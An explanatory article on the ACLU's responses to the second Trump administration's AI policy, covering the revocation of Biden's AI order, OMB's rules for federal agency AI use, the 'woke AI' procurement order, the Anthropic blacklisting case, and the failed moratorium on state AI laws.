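# The ACLU and AI policy under the second Trump administration

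## The Biden-era AI rules and their revocation

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit founded in 1920, defends individual rights under the U.S. Constitution and laws. It has opposed most of the second Trump administration's policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2025, the administration has revoked President Joe Biden's main order on AI, issued its own rules, and tried to stop the states from regulating the technology. The ACLU has fought hardest over the states' power to regulate, but it welcomed parts of the administration's new rules for federal agencies.

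The ACLU works on federal policy by lobbying Congress and the White House, signing joint letters with other civil rights groups, and bringing lawsuits. Before some votes, it also warns members of Congress that it will score the vote, which means counting it in the ACLU's published record of how each member treated civil liberties. Its affiliates do similar work in the states.

The ACLU's interest in AI grew out of its older work on discrimination. Its *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, a page about its Racial Justice Program, lists employment, housing and credit as the organization's main areas. Employers use software to sort job applications, and landlords use it to screen tenants. The software finds patterns in past data, so it can keep excluding groups that past decisions excluded. Deleting race or sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other facts, such as a ZIP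 code, can act as proxies for them. The ACLU's *Centering Equity, Safety, and Non-Discrimination in an Executive Order on AI* (2023), a letter to Vice President Kamala Harris, made this point about proxies.

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system unlawfully or unfairly disadvantages a protected group. One of the ACLU's examples was Meta, Facebook's parent company, which settled in June 2022 after the Justice Department accused it of using algorithms to target housing ads in ways that broke the Fair Housing Act. People excluded by such a system never see the ad, so they have little reason to complain. The ACLU therefore wanted developers and users to test systems for discrimination before and after release, instead of waiting for victims to come forward.

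### Disparate impact and preemption

Much of the argument over AI and civil rights concerns disparate impact, a legal test under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even without intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court introduced the test in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The employment version is part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex and national origin.

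A disparate-impact case usually has three steps. First, the worker shows that a particular practice screens out a protected group at a markedly higher rate. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves that, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer about as well and exclude fewer people from the group.

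*Select Issues* (2023), published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination, gives an example in which 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a personality test that an algorithm scores. 48 white and 12 Black applicants advance, so the selection rates are 60% and 30%, a ratio of 50%. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 80% suggests a substantial difference, which the employer here would need to explain. The rule is only a rough screen. A smaller gap can matter when an employer makes many selections, and courts often prefer a test of statistical significance.

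This test matters more for software than for a human manager. A plaintiff can look for evidence of a manager's motives in emails or remarks, but a scoring model has no motives. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, many claims about algorithms would fail at the start.

States have split on this point. Illinois bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, while Texas requires proof of intent (National Law Review, *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance*, 2026). Whether such state laws survive depends on preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law expressly. Courts can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Federal regulations can preempt state law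 too, but only within the power Congress gave the agency. A president cannot cancel a state law simply by signing an order.

### How the federal rules differed in force

Few of the Biden-era protections specific to AI were statutes, and this decided how quickly a new president could remove them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the president's signature | Everyone it covers | Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
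| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; private parties only where a statute supplies the power | A president signs another order |
| OMB memorandum | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House | Federal agencies | OMB rescinds or replaces it |
| Agency guidance | An agency, sometimes its chair alone | No member of the public; it explains how the agency reads the law | The agency withdraws it |

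A president can rescind an earlier executive order alone and with immediate effect, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Additional Recissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) notes. Agencies can withdraw guidance almost as quickly. According to the employment law firm Littler, the full Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) does not vote on its "technical assistance" documents, so a new chair can take them down without anyone else's agreement.

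The OMB memorandum on federal use of AI was somewhat more durable because it rested on a statute as well as Biden's order. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to set policy on how agencies acquire and use AI, including best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory impact. OMB could therefore rewrite its policy, but it could not lawfully leave agencies without one. The ACLU cited the act in its 2023 letter.

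### What Executive Order 14110 required

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register and consisted mostly of tasks for agencies, many with deadlines.

The firmest duties on private companies concerned the largest models. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models capable enough to pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and their safety test results. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model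 trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

On civil rights Biden mostly told agencies to apply laws that already existed:

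- The Attorney General had 90 days to have the heads of the federal civil rights offices brought together to discuss discrimination by automated systems.
- The Department of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant screening.
- The Department of Health and Human Services had 180 days to publish a plan for automated systems in public benefits, covering matters such as appeals to a human reviewer.
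- The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring.

The order did not bind independent regulators. For instance, Biden could only encourage the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to have lenders check their models for bias.

Biden gave OMB 150 days to write rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. OMB issued them in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10, which set minimum practices, such as testing and impact assessment, for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In October 2024 it added M-24-18, on how agencies buy AI.

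Neither memorandum covered national security systems. Biden's order handled those separately, giving his advisers 270 days to propose a national security memorandum, which he signed in October 2024. The trade news site MeriTalk reported that the national security memorandum contained guidance for the intelligence agencies and made the AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Commerce Department, the industry's main point of contact in government. The ACLU had asked for more than this, seeking binding protections across the whole government, including intelligence and law enforcement, and across the private sector.

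Private employers got guidance. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, lists the main documents. In May 2022 the EEOC explained how hiring software could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), for example by screening out people whose disabilities affect their scores. A year later it issued the Title VII document that contains the worked example above. In it the EEOC also warned that an employer could be liable for a tool designed by a vendor, even if the vendor had wrongly assured the employer that the tool was fair. An employer could also be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory version of an algorithm that had come up during development.

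In April 2024, the Labor Department added a bulletin on AI and wage, leave and other employment laws, and a guide for federal contractors. It published best practices for employers and developers that October. All three documents carried out instructions in Biden's order. The two EEOC documents came out before he signed it.

### The revocation

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, saying it stifled innovation. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which also revoked many of Biden's other orders. Its preamble gave general reasons, including the claim that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" had corrupted federal institutions by replacing merit with preference.

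Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which dealt specifically with AI and made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. Three White House advisers had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with that aim. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. Where they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime, so a rule could lose much of its effect before it was formally changed. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, and his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

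The administration gave its reasons in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). It said Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". It argued that the burden on companies that build and deploy AI would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's technological lead, and with it economic and national security. The administration also objected to the content of Biden's policy, saying that American AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

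The fact sheet does not identify which requirements were too heavy or estimate their cost. Biden's order put few direct duties on companies, and those fell mainly on developers of very large models, owners of large computing clusters and cloud providers. It created no new legal obligation for an employer using a résumé scanner. The administration's case is stronger if one counts indirect pressure, since a company that reads federal guidance about liability may test or drop its software without being ordered to.

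Critics also doubted that the break with the past was so sharp. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told MeriTalk that the agencies' work under Biden's order largely matched Trump's own first-term AI priorities. MeriTalk also reported that federal agencies more than doubled their uses of AI in a year while the order was in force, from 757 to over 1,700. Those figures cover only the government's own use, while the administration's complaint was mainly about private companies.

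### What fell and what stayed

Some protections ended when Trump signed the revocation on 20 January. The Commerce Department no longer had a presidential instruction to collect reports on large models, and other agencies were no longer instructed to coordinate on algorithmic discrimination. Few one-off tasks remained to cancel. The law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) notes that by the end of 2024 the Biden administration was reporting that agencies had met nearly all their deadlines. Revoking the order did not withdraw the documents agencies had already finished, and each had to be withdrawn separately.

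Agencies withdrew their AI guidance to employers in about a week. The Labor Department pulled its best practices in the week of the inauguration, and the EEOC removed its AI documents on Monday, 27 January, according to Cullen (2025), in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach*. Andrea Lucas had just become the EEOC's acting chair. The EEOC went further than the text of Executive Order 14179 required, since Trump had ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's order and the EEOC's two main documents predated that order. The pages were still missing when the National Law Review checked in March 2026.

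M-24-10 and M-24-18 stayed in force until OMB replaced them in April 2025. The revocation also did not withdraw the national security memorandum, which was a separate document, but the review Trump ordered covered it. The EEOC's enforcement plan for 2024 to 2028, which made discrimination by AI a priority, lasted longer because only a quorum of commissioners could change it. The Commission replaced it on 4 June 2026 (EEOC, 2026).

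Trump's two January orders did not change the civil rights statutes, because an executive order cannot amend a statute. Title VII, the ADA and the Fair Housing Act apply to decisions made with software as they do to any others. Joseph Lockinger, a Cooley lawyer who represents employers, told Cullen that the lost guidance had mostly just said that existing law applies to AI tools. He expected the agencies to conduct fewer investigations but did not expect workers to stop suing. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology considered the loss more serious, because companies rely on informal guidance where courts have not yet ruled.

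Both were partly right. *Mobley v. Workday*, a suit over hiring software, has gone ahead without the guidance. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites running Workday's software, and he alleges that the software screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal court let his age claims proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, the National Law Review reports. The court has not found that Workday discriminated.

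Federal enforcement, however, has weakened. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority. The EEOC has since cut many of its in-house statisticians and labor economists, who build such cases, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further, issuing an opinion that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact under Title VII is unconstitutional. The Justice Department's summary of the opinion argues that employers who face liability for unequal outcomes, whatever their likely intent, come under pressure to discriminate by race to even out the numbers.

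The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion does not change the text of Title VII, and that workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims or sue under state law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on disparate impact in hiring.

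## The ACLU and the new rules for federal agencies

When OMB began rewriting M-24-10 in early 2025, the ACLU expected little of it to survive. Olga Akselrod and Cody Venzke, two of its lawyers, wrote in Trump's first weeks in office that he was "set to completely roll back the fledgling protections" of the Biden years. Besides the repeals already under way, they worried about a new order in which Trump told agencies to "integrate modern technology" into federal hiring. They feared agencies would adopt unproven game-like tests, automated video interviews and chatbots.

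The administration complained that Biden's rules slowed AI down. Akselrod and Venzke replied that testing and openness help innovation, because they show whether a tool works. A test before launch can reveal that software breaks civil rights law or does its job badly. An agency that skips the test may pay for the software and then again to correct its mistakes. They wrote that government systems launched without such checks had already led to "costly, inaccurate, and inefficient outcomes", and that people had lost benefits or come under suspicion of fraud because of faulty automated decisions.

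This argument is strongest for systems that make decisions about people, where an error can cut off someone's income. It is weaker for a tool that summarizes documents, where errors do less harm but testing still takes time. M-24-10 already allowed for this difference by not applying its minimum practices to low-risk tools. Akselrod and Venzke did not estimate what the tests cost or how much waste they prevent.

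### The coalition letter of March 2025

In a letter of 6 March, the ACLU (2025) and 12 other organizations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Urban League, asked OMB's director, Russell Vought, to keep the transparency rules and minimum practices in M-24-10.

The main transparency rule required agencies to publish inventories of their AI "use cases", the specific tasks they use AI for. The entries had to be in plain language and detailed enough for the public to understand what the AI was doing. Agencies also had to notify a person when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits, and explain how to appeal. The coalition linked this requirement to due process, the constitutional rule that the government must give people notice and a chance to respond before taking away their liberty or property.

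The minimum practices required an agency to weigh a system's benefits against its risks, test it in realistic conditions and get an independent review before launching it. After launch, the agency had to keep monitoring the system and stop using it if the risks stayed unacceptably high.

The coalition gave three reasons for keeping these rules:

- AI was already affecting people's lives through government decisions, so the public needed to know about it and agencies needed to check it for harm.
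- Federal law required the provisions. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 tells agencies to keep inventories, and the coalition cited the AI in Government Act of 2020 in support of the minimum practices.
- Trump had started much of this himself. In December 2020 he ordered the first inventories and told agencies to use AI in ways that protect privacy and civil rights.

The legal argument was solid for the inventories but weaker for the minimum practices. The 2020 act does not specify the tests in M-24-10 or require agencies to tell people about adverse decisions made with AI, so OMB had considerable freedom over the details.

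### What OMB kept and dropped

OMB replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Vought told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks", reuse one another's code and buy American AI where possible. He also described good governance as a way to speed up innovation, a position close to the ACLU's.

M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. Vought merged them into "high-impact AI". A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, or access to housing, credit and jobs. A system can qualify even if a human approves each decision. But an agency may still argue that a score was only one factor among several, and so not a "principal basis"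 for the decision.

| Matter | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Public inventory | Yearly, in plain language | Yearly; OMB sets the details separately |
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to actual use | Must reflect expected real-world outcomes |
| Weighing benefits and risks | Agencies should not use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks | Agencies record benefits and possible harms, and an official signs to accept the risk |
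| Independent review | Required | Required, by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system |
| Discrimination | Agencies check for significant differences in performance between demographic groups | Agencies describe any data on protected classes and plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination |
| Monitoring | Required | Required |
| Stopping use | Required if risks remain unacceptable | Required if the agency cannot properly reduce the risks |
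| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | No express requirement |
| Human review and appeal | Required, with exceptions | Required "when appropriate" |
| Opting out of AI | Available for some AI affecting rights | Only in pilot programs, when possible |

Most of the framework survived, including the agencies' chief AI officers and the training for staff who operate AI. On the day OMB released the memorandum, the ACLU praised the continued requirements for testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and appeals. Venzke said agencies would have to make sure that AI was "up to the task, fair, and safe" before using it to decide who gets a job, a mortgage or benefits.

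The ACLU's main criticism was the loss of express notice, because people can't challenge an error they don't know about. If software wrongly flags a benefits claim as fraudulent and the agency denies it, other laws may still require the agency to tell the claimant about the denial, and M-25-21 still calls for an appeal. But the claimant may never learn that software was involved, and may argue the wrong point on appeal.

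Two other losses matter as much. Under M-24-10, agencies had to compare how well a system worked for different demographic groups, which could expose harmful patterns even if nobody intended them. M-25-21 has no equally specific test, although agencies must still watch for violations of civil rights law. Under M-24-10, agencies also could not use AI unless its benefits outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, an official can accept the risk by signing the assessment, though the agency must stop using the AI if it cannot properly reduce the risk.

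OMB also shortened the list of AI uses that it presumes need safeguards. The list still includes identifying criminal suspects, predicting crime and limiting protected speech. Several M-24-10 examples that the coalition had cited are gone, including detecting emotions, monitoring children in school, copying a person's voice without consent, and making recommendations about child custody. The employment entry now refers specifically to federal jobs.

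An unlisted use can still count as high-impact under the general definition. An official who wants to treat a listed use as low-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision. Agencies don't have to do either for an unlisted use, so they can leave it outside the rules without telling anyone.

Akselrod and Venzke's prediction was therefore largely wrong about the government's own use of AI. It was more accurate about private employers, since agencies had withdrawn most of their AI guidance for those employers. The coalition's letter may have influenced OMB, but other explanations are just as plausible. OMB had a statutory duty to issue a policy, and Vought based M-25-21 partly on Trump's own 2020 order.

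### Waivers, pilots and the 2026 deadline

The strength of the new rules also depends on their exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". M-24-10 had allowed waivers on the same grounds.

Vought attached several controls to these waivers. The chief AI officer must give written reasons, cannot delegate the decision and must renew each waiver annually. The officer must also report each new waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary as far as the law allows. These controls make it harder to grant a waiver quietly. But "unacceptable impediment" is a broad phrase, and the officer who applies it is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

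Pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. The exemption makes sense for small trials, since an agency may need them to learn whether a system works. However, M-25-21 sets no maximum number of people or months, so a pilot could affect many people before the full rules apply.

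Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices for high-impact AI. The original deadline under M-24-10 was 1 December 2024, so the new memorandum gave them another 16 months. After the new deadline, an agency had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply, unless a waiver or the pilot exemption applied.

OMB can check compliance through reviews and by asking agencies for their records. Outsiders have to rely on what agencies publish, mainly their inventories, compliance plans and summaries of waivers. The first compliance plans were due by 30 September 2025, with new ones every two years until 2036. An inventory entry can show that an agency uses a system, but not that it tested the system well. M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so people harmed by a breach cannot sue under it and would need a claim under a statute or the Constitution.

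### Rules on "ideological bias"

M-25-21 deals mainly with how agencies use AI. On 23 July 2025, the day the administration published the AI Action Plan, Trump also set rules for the content that AI systems produce by signing Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order applies when federal agencies buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

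Trump set two principles for these models. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", its developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

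The administration argued that people increasingly rely on AI for facts, and that the government should not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to a political agenda. Its best example was an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders. The problem was real, and in February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate images. The administration also stressed that the order covered government purchases, and that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to private customers.

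The ACLU objected to the same policy in the Action Plan, which called for federal contractors to supply systems "free from top-down ideological bias". It warned that the policy could limit AI output on race, gender, climate or inequality.

The two sides differ over who decides what counts as neutral. Few people would defend inaccurate pictures of the founders, but Trump's order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its leading example of ideology, and counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. A factual answer about discrimination may need to discuss both concepts. A vendor might make its model avoid such subjects to keep its contract, even if the order does not require it to.

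The government has wide freedom to choose what it buys, so the order does not directly censor private AI. The ACLU is concerned about indirect effects. A company that sells the same model to agencies and the public may adjust it for everyone to satisfy the government. However, Trump told OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and test results, which puts less pressure on them to change the model's answers.

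OMB carried out the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. It told agencies to ask vendors for information about their models and to give users a way to report answers that break the two principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memorandum relies heavily on disclosure, so it is milder than a list of forbidden answers. But vendors could still lose contracts, and agencies must still judge what is neutral.

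The Action Plan also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to remove references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the framework in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The requested change was part of a wider aim to protect free speech and keep "social engineering" out of AI. The plan did not itself change the framework, which only NIST can revise.

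The ACLU argued that the deletions could stop developers from considering discriminatory harms and might dismantle some of the few existing safeguards against bias. This overstates the deletions' legal effect. Companies can test their software for bias even if a voluntary guide doesn't mention it, and deleting a reference to DEI does not make discrimination legal. M-25-21 also lists discriminatory output as a risk that agencies should consider.

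The ACLU has a better case about incentives. Companies are more likely to pay for bias testing when official guidance recommends it. The EEOC had already withdrawn its advice on hiring software. If NIST also gave discrimination less attention, compliance officers would have one fewer government document to cite when asking for a testing budget.

### The Anthropic case

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and its minimum practices do not bind the intelligence agencies, so the ACLU has pressed for limits on military surveillance in court. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from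 using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic challenged the label in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported the company on surveillance but took no position on weapons in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed on 16 March. They argued that agencies already buy Americans' location and browsing data without a warrant, and that AI can quickly combine it into detailed profiles. They wrote that the government's promise to use AI only for "lawful" purposes offers little protection because privacy law has not caught up, and that Anthropic had a right to speak out about the danger. The court accepted the brief but refused to suspend the label in April, and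 ruled for the government by 2–1 on 25 September. The majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable, citing the danger that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It rejected Anthropic's claim that he had punished the company for its views. A federal judge in San Francisco had reached the opposite conclusion on that claim in August, when she struck down a parallel label under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive branch since 2018.

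## The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

After federal agencies withdrew their guidance to employers, state and city laws were the main rules written specifically for private companies' use of AI. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws to H.R. 1, the budget bill that Trump called his "big, beautiful bill".

Their choice of a budget bill affected how many votes the moratorium would need in the Senate. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by prolonging debate. Under a procedure called budget reconciliation, senators can pass a bill on taxes and spending with a simple majority, but the Byrd rule bars provisions that have no effect on the budget, or only an incidental one. If a senator objects to such a provision, its supporters need 60 votes to keep it. The Senate parliamentarian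 advises on whether a provision breaks the rule.

### The House text

The House passed the bill by 215–214 on 22 May, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Section 43201 gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems, partly with AI, and subsection (c) contained the moratorium. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, it barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still pass such laws but would have little reason to.

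The bill took its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. It defined an "automated decision system" as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, that produces a simplified output, such as a score, that would "materially influence or replace human decision making". This definition covers software that scans résumés or scores tenants, and probably much older software that ranks people with ordinary statistics.

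States could still enforce any provision whose violation was a crime. Other laws had to meet three conditions, which the drafters joined with the word "and":

- The law's primary purpose and effect was to help people deploy AI, or to speed up procedures such as permits so that they could adopt it.
- The law put no substantive requirement on AI, such as testing, documentation or liability. There were exceptions for requirements under federal law, and for those in a "generally applicable" law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way.
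- Any fee was reasonable, based on cost and no different from the fee for comparable systems.

Critics of the moratorium disagreed about which laws it would have stopped. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025), Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed 17 states whose privacy laws let people opt out of automated profiling, and concluded that the moratorium would prevent them from enforcing those provisions against AI systems. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel 2025), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the profiling provision in Texas's privacy law as only "possibly" at risk. They also differed over a New Hampshire law that limits how state agencies use AI. Cantwell included it because agencies buy commercial AI products, while Haykel thought it would probably survive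 because it did not appear to regulate interstate commerce.

### Broadband money and the five-year compromise

A direct ban was vulnerable under the Byrd rule because its main purpose was to limit the states' powers. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, therefore tied the ban to federal money. The version he released on 5 June required states to pause their AI laws if they wanted money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund paid out through the states. Haykel notes that this version also dropped the exception for criminal penalties. The parliamentarian accepted the new approach.

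A state could now legally keep its AI laws by refusing the money, but the two sides disagreed about how much it would have to refuse. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, Cruz's staff described an "optional $500 million state AI program". Cantwell objected that the language released on 25 June still put $42 billion at risk, according to the committee Democrats' *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On Cruz's account, a state that refused would lose its share of the $500 million, a sum equal to about 1% of BEAD, while on Cantwell's it could lose its whole BEAD grant.

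Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium because she thought it would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on an amendment, No. 2602, that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted certain state laws, including some on child safety. The exemptions applied only to laws that did not place a disproportionate burden on AI. Cantwell's side warned that this test was vague and that technology companies would use it to challenge almost any consumer protection law in court. The labor federation AFL-CIO (2025) called the amendment "dangerously worse than the original version".

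Blackburn dropped the deal in less than a day. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the new language could still let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

### The case for a moratorium

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the fullest case for blocking state AI laws. In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), they counted about 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first months of 2025, most of them in the states. They feared a "patchwork" of laws that would define AI differently and impose different duties on the same product. New York legislators, for example, were considering a bill to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. If several states passed similar bills, a developer might need a different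 auditor in each state, measuring different things.

The cost would fall hardest on small firms, since a large company can spread its legal costs over many more customers. Frazier and Thierer quoted Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who signed his state's broad AI law in 2024 but warned that varying state rules would deter competition. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz's committee in May that it was hard to imagine how his company could comply with 50 sets of rules.

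They also argued that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. Many leading models come from California, so a California law on how developers build them could in effect set policy for the whole country. Cruz and his allies also cited the race with China. His committee argued that the measure would attract investment and protect researchers and small businesses from inconsistent state laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers agreed.

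The count of 1,000 bills makes the patchwork look worse than it was. Most bills never become law, and some of those counted would only study AI or promote its use, which Frazier and Thierer themselves praised. They also reported that lawmakers from more than 45 states were working together on a uniform law against AI discrimination. They disliked that law, but it would have reduced the differences between states. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found in September that no state was close to setting national policy for the whole AI industry, and that a blanket federal ban was "likely unnecessary for now". It considered the case for federal rules strongest for the development of AI models. The patchwork argument is weaker for hiring software, because employers that operate in several states already must follow different state employment laws.

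Supporters pointed to earlier laws in which Congress had restrained regulation to help a new industry. In 1998, Congress stopped states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce. But that law dealt only with taxes, whereas the moratorium would have covered nearly every kind of AI rule. Frazier and Thierer's other example of a moratorium, a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, held back federal regulation and did not limit the states.

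### The ACLU's case

On 30 June, the day before the vote, Venzke (2025) wrote to senators for the ACLU, urging them to vote for amendment No. 2763, by Cantwell and the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey, which would strike the moratorium from the bill. The ACLU said it would include the vote in its scorecard of senators' voting records.

Venzke argued that the moratorium would undermine state protections against AI that discriminates in housing, credit, education and employment, and would stop states from responding to newer problems such as deepfakes and chatbots. He described state laws as a foundation for federal legislation, since Congress could learn from what the states had tried. He also objected that the link with BEAD would force a state to choose between regulating AI and bringing broadband to people who lacked it. This objection is much stronger if a state's whole broadband grant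 was at risk than if the state stood to lose only a share of the extra $500 million.

The ACLU had also signed a joint letter of 12 June, organized by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2025), a coalition of more than 240 groups. The signers objected that Congress would block state laws without having adopted comprehensive safeguards of its own. They listed laws at risk, including rules in Colorado, Washington and Virginia that require independent testing or accuracy standards for facial recognition. They connected these rules to wrongful arrests, noting that six of the seven people then known to have been misidentified by the technology were Black. They wanted senators to remove the whole provision and said no edits could fix it.

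The ACLU did not sign two other coalition letters to Congress. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) was sent on 19 May, and Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a version for the Senate, was sent on 25 June. The Leadership Conference, whose board includes the ACLU, signed both.

### Would existing civil rights law have been enough?

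Supporters of the moratorium replied that discrimination would remain illegal. In the question-and-answer paper *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote that states could still apply their ordinary civil rights and consumer protection laws to AI. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, as saying there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". They objected to laws that single out AI, especially those that make companies prove a product is safe before anyone has shown that it causes harm.

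David Brody, a civil rights lawyer, argued in *The Big Beautiful Bill Could Decimate Legal Accountability for Tech* (2025) that the House text would have stopped the ordinary laws too. Its three conditions were joined by "and", so a law had to meet all three to be exempt. A state civil rights law might meet the second condition by treating software and people alike, but it would fail the first because its primary purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. Frazier and Thierer described the conditions as if each were a separate exception.

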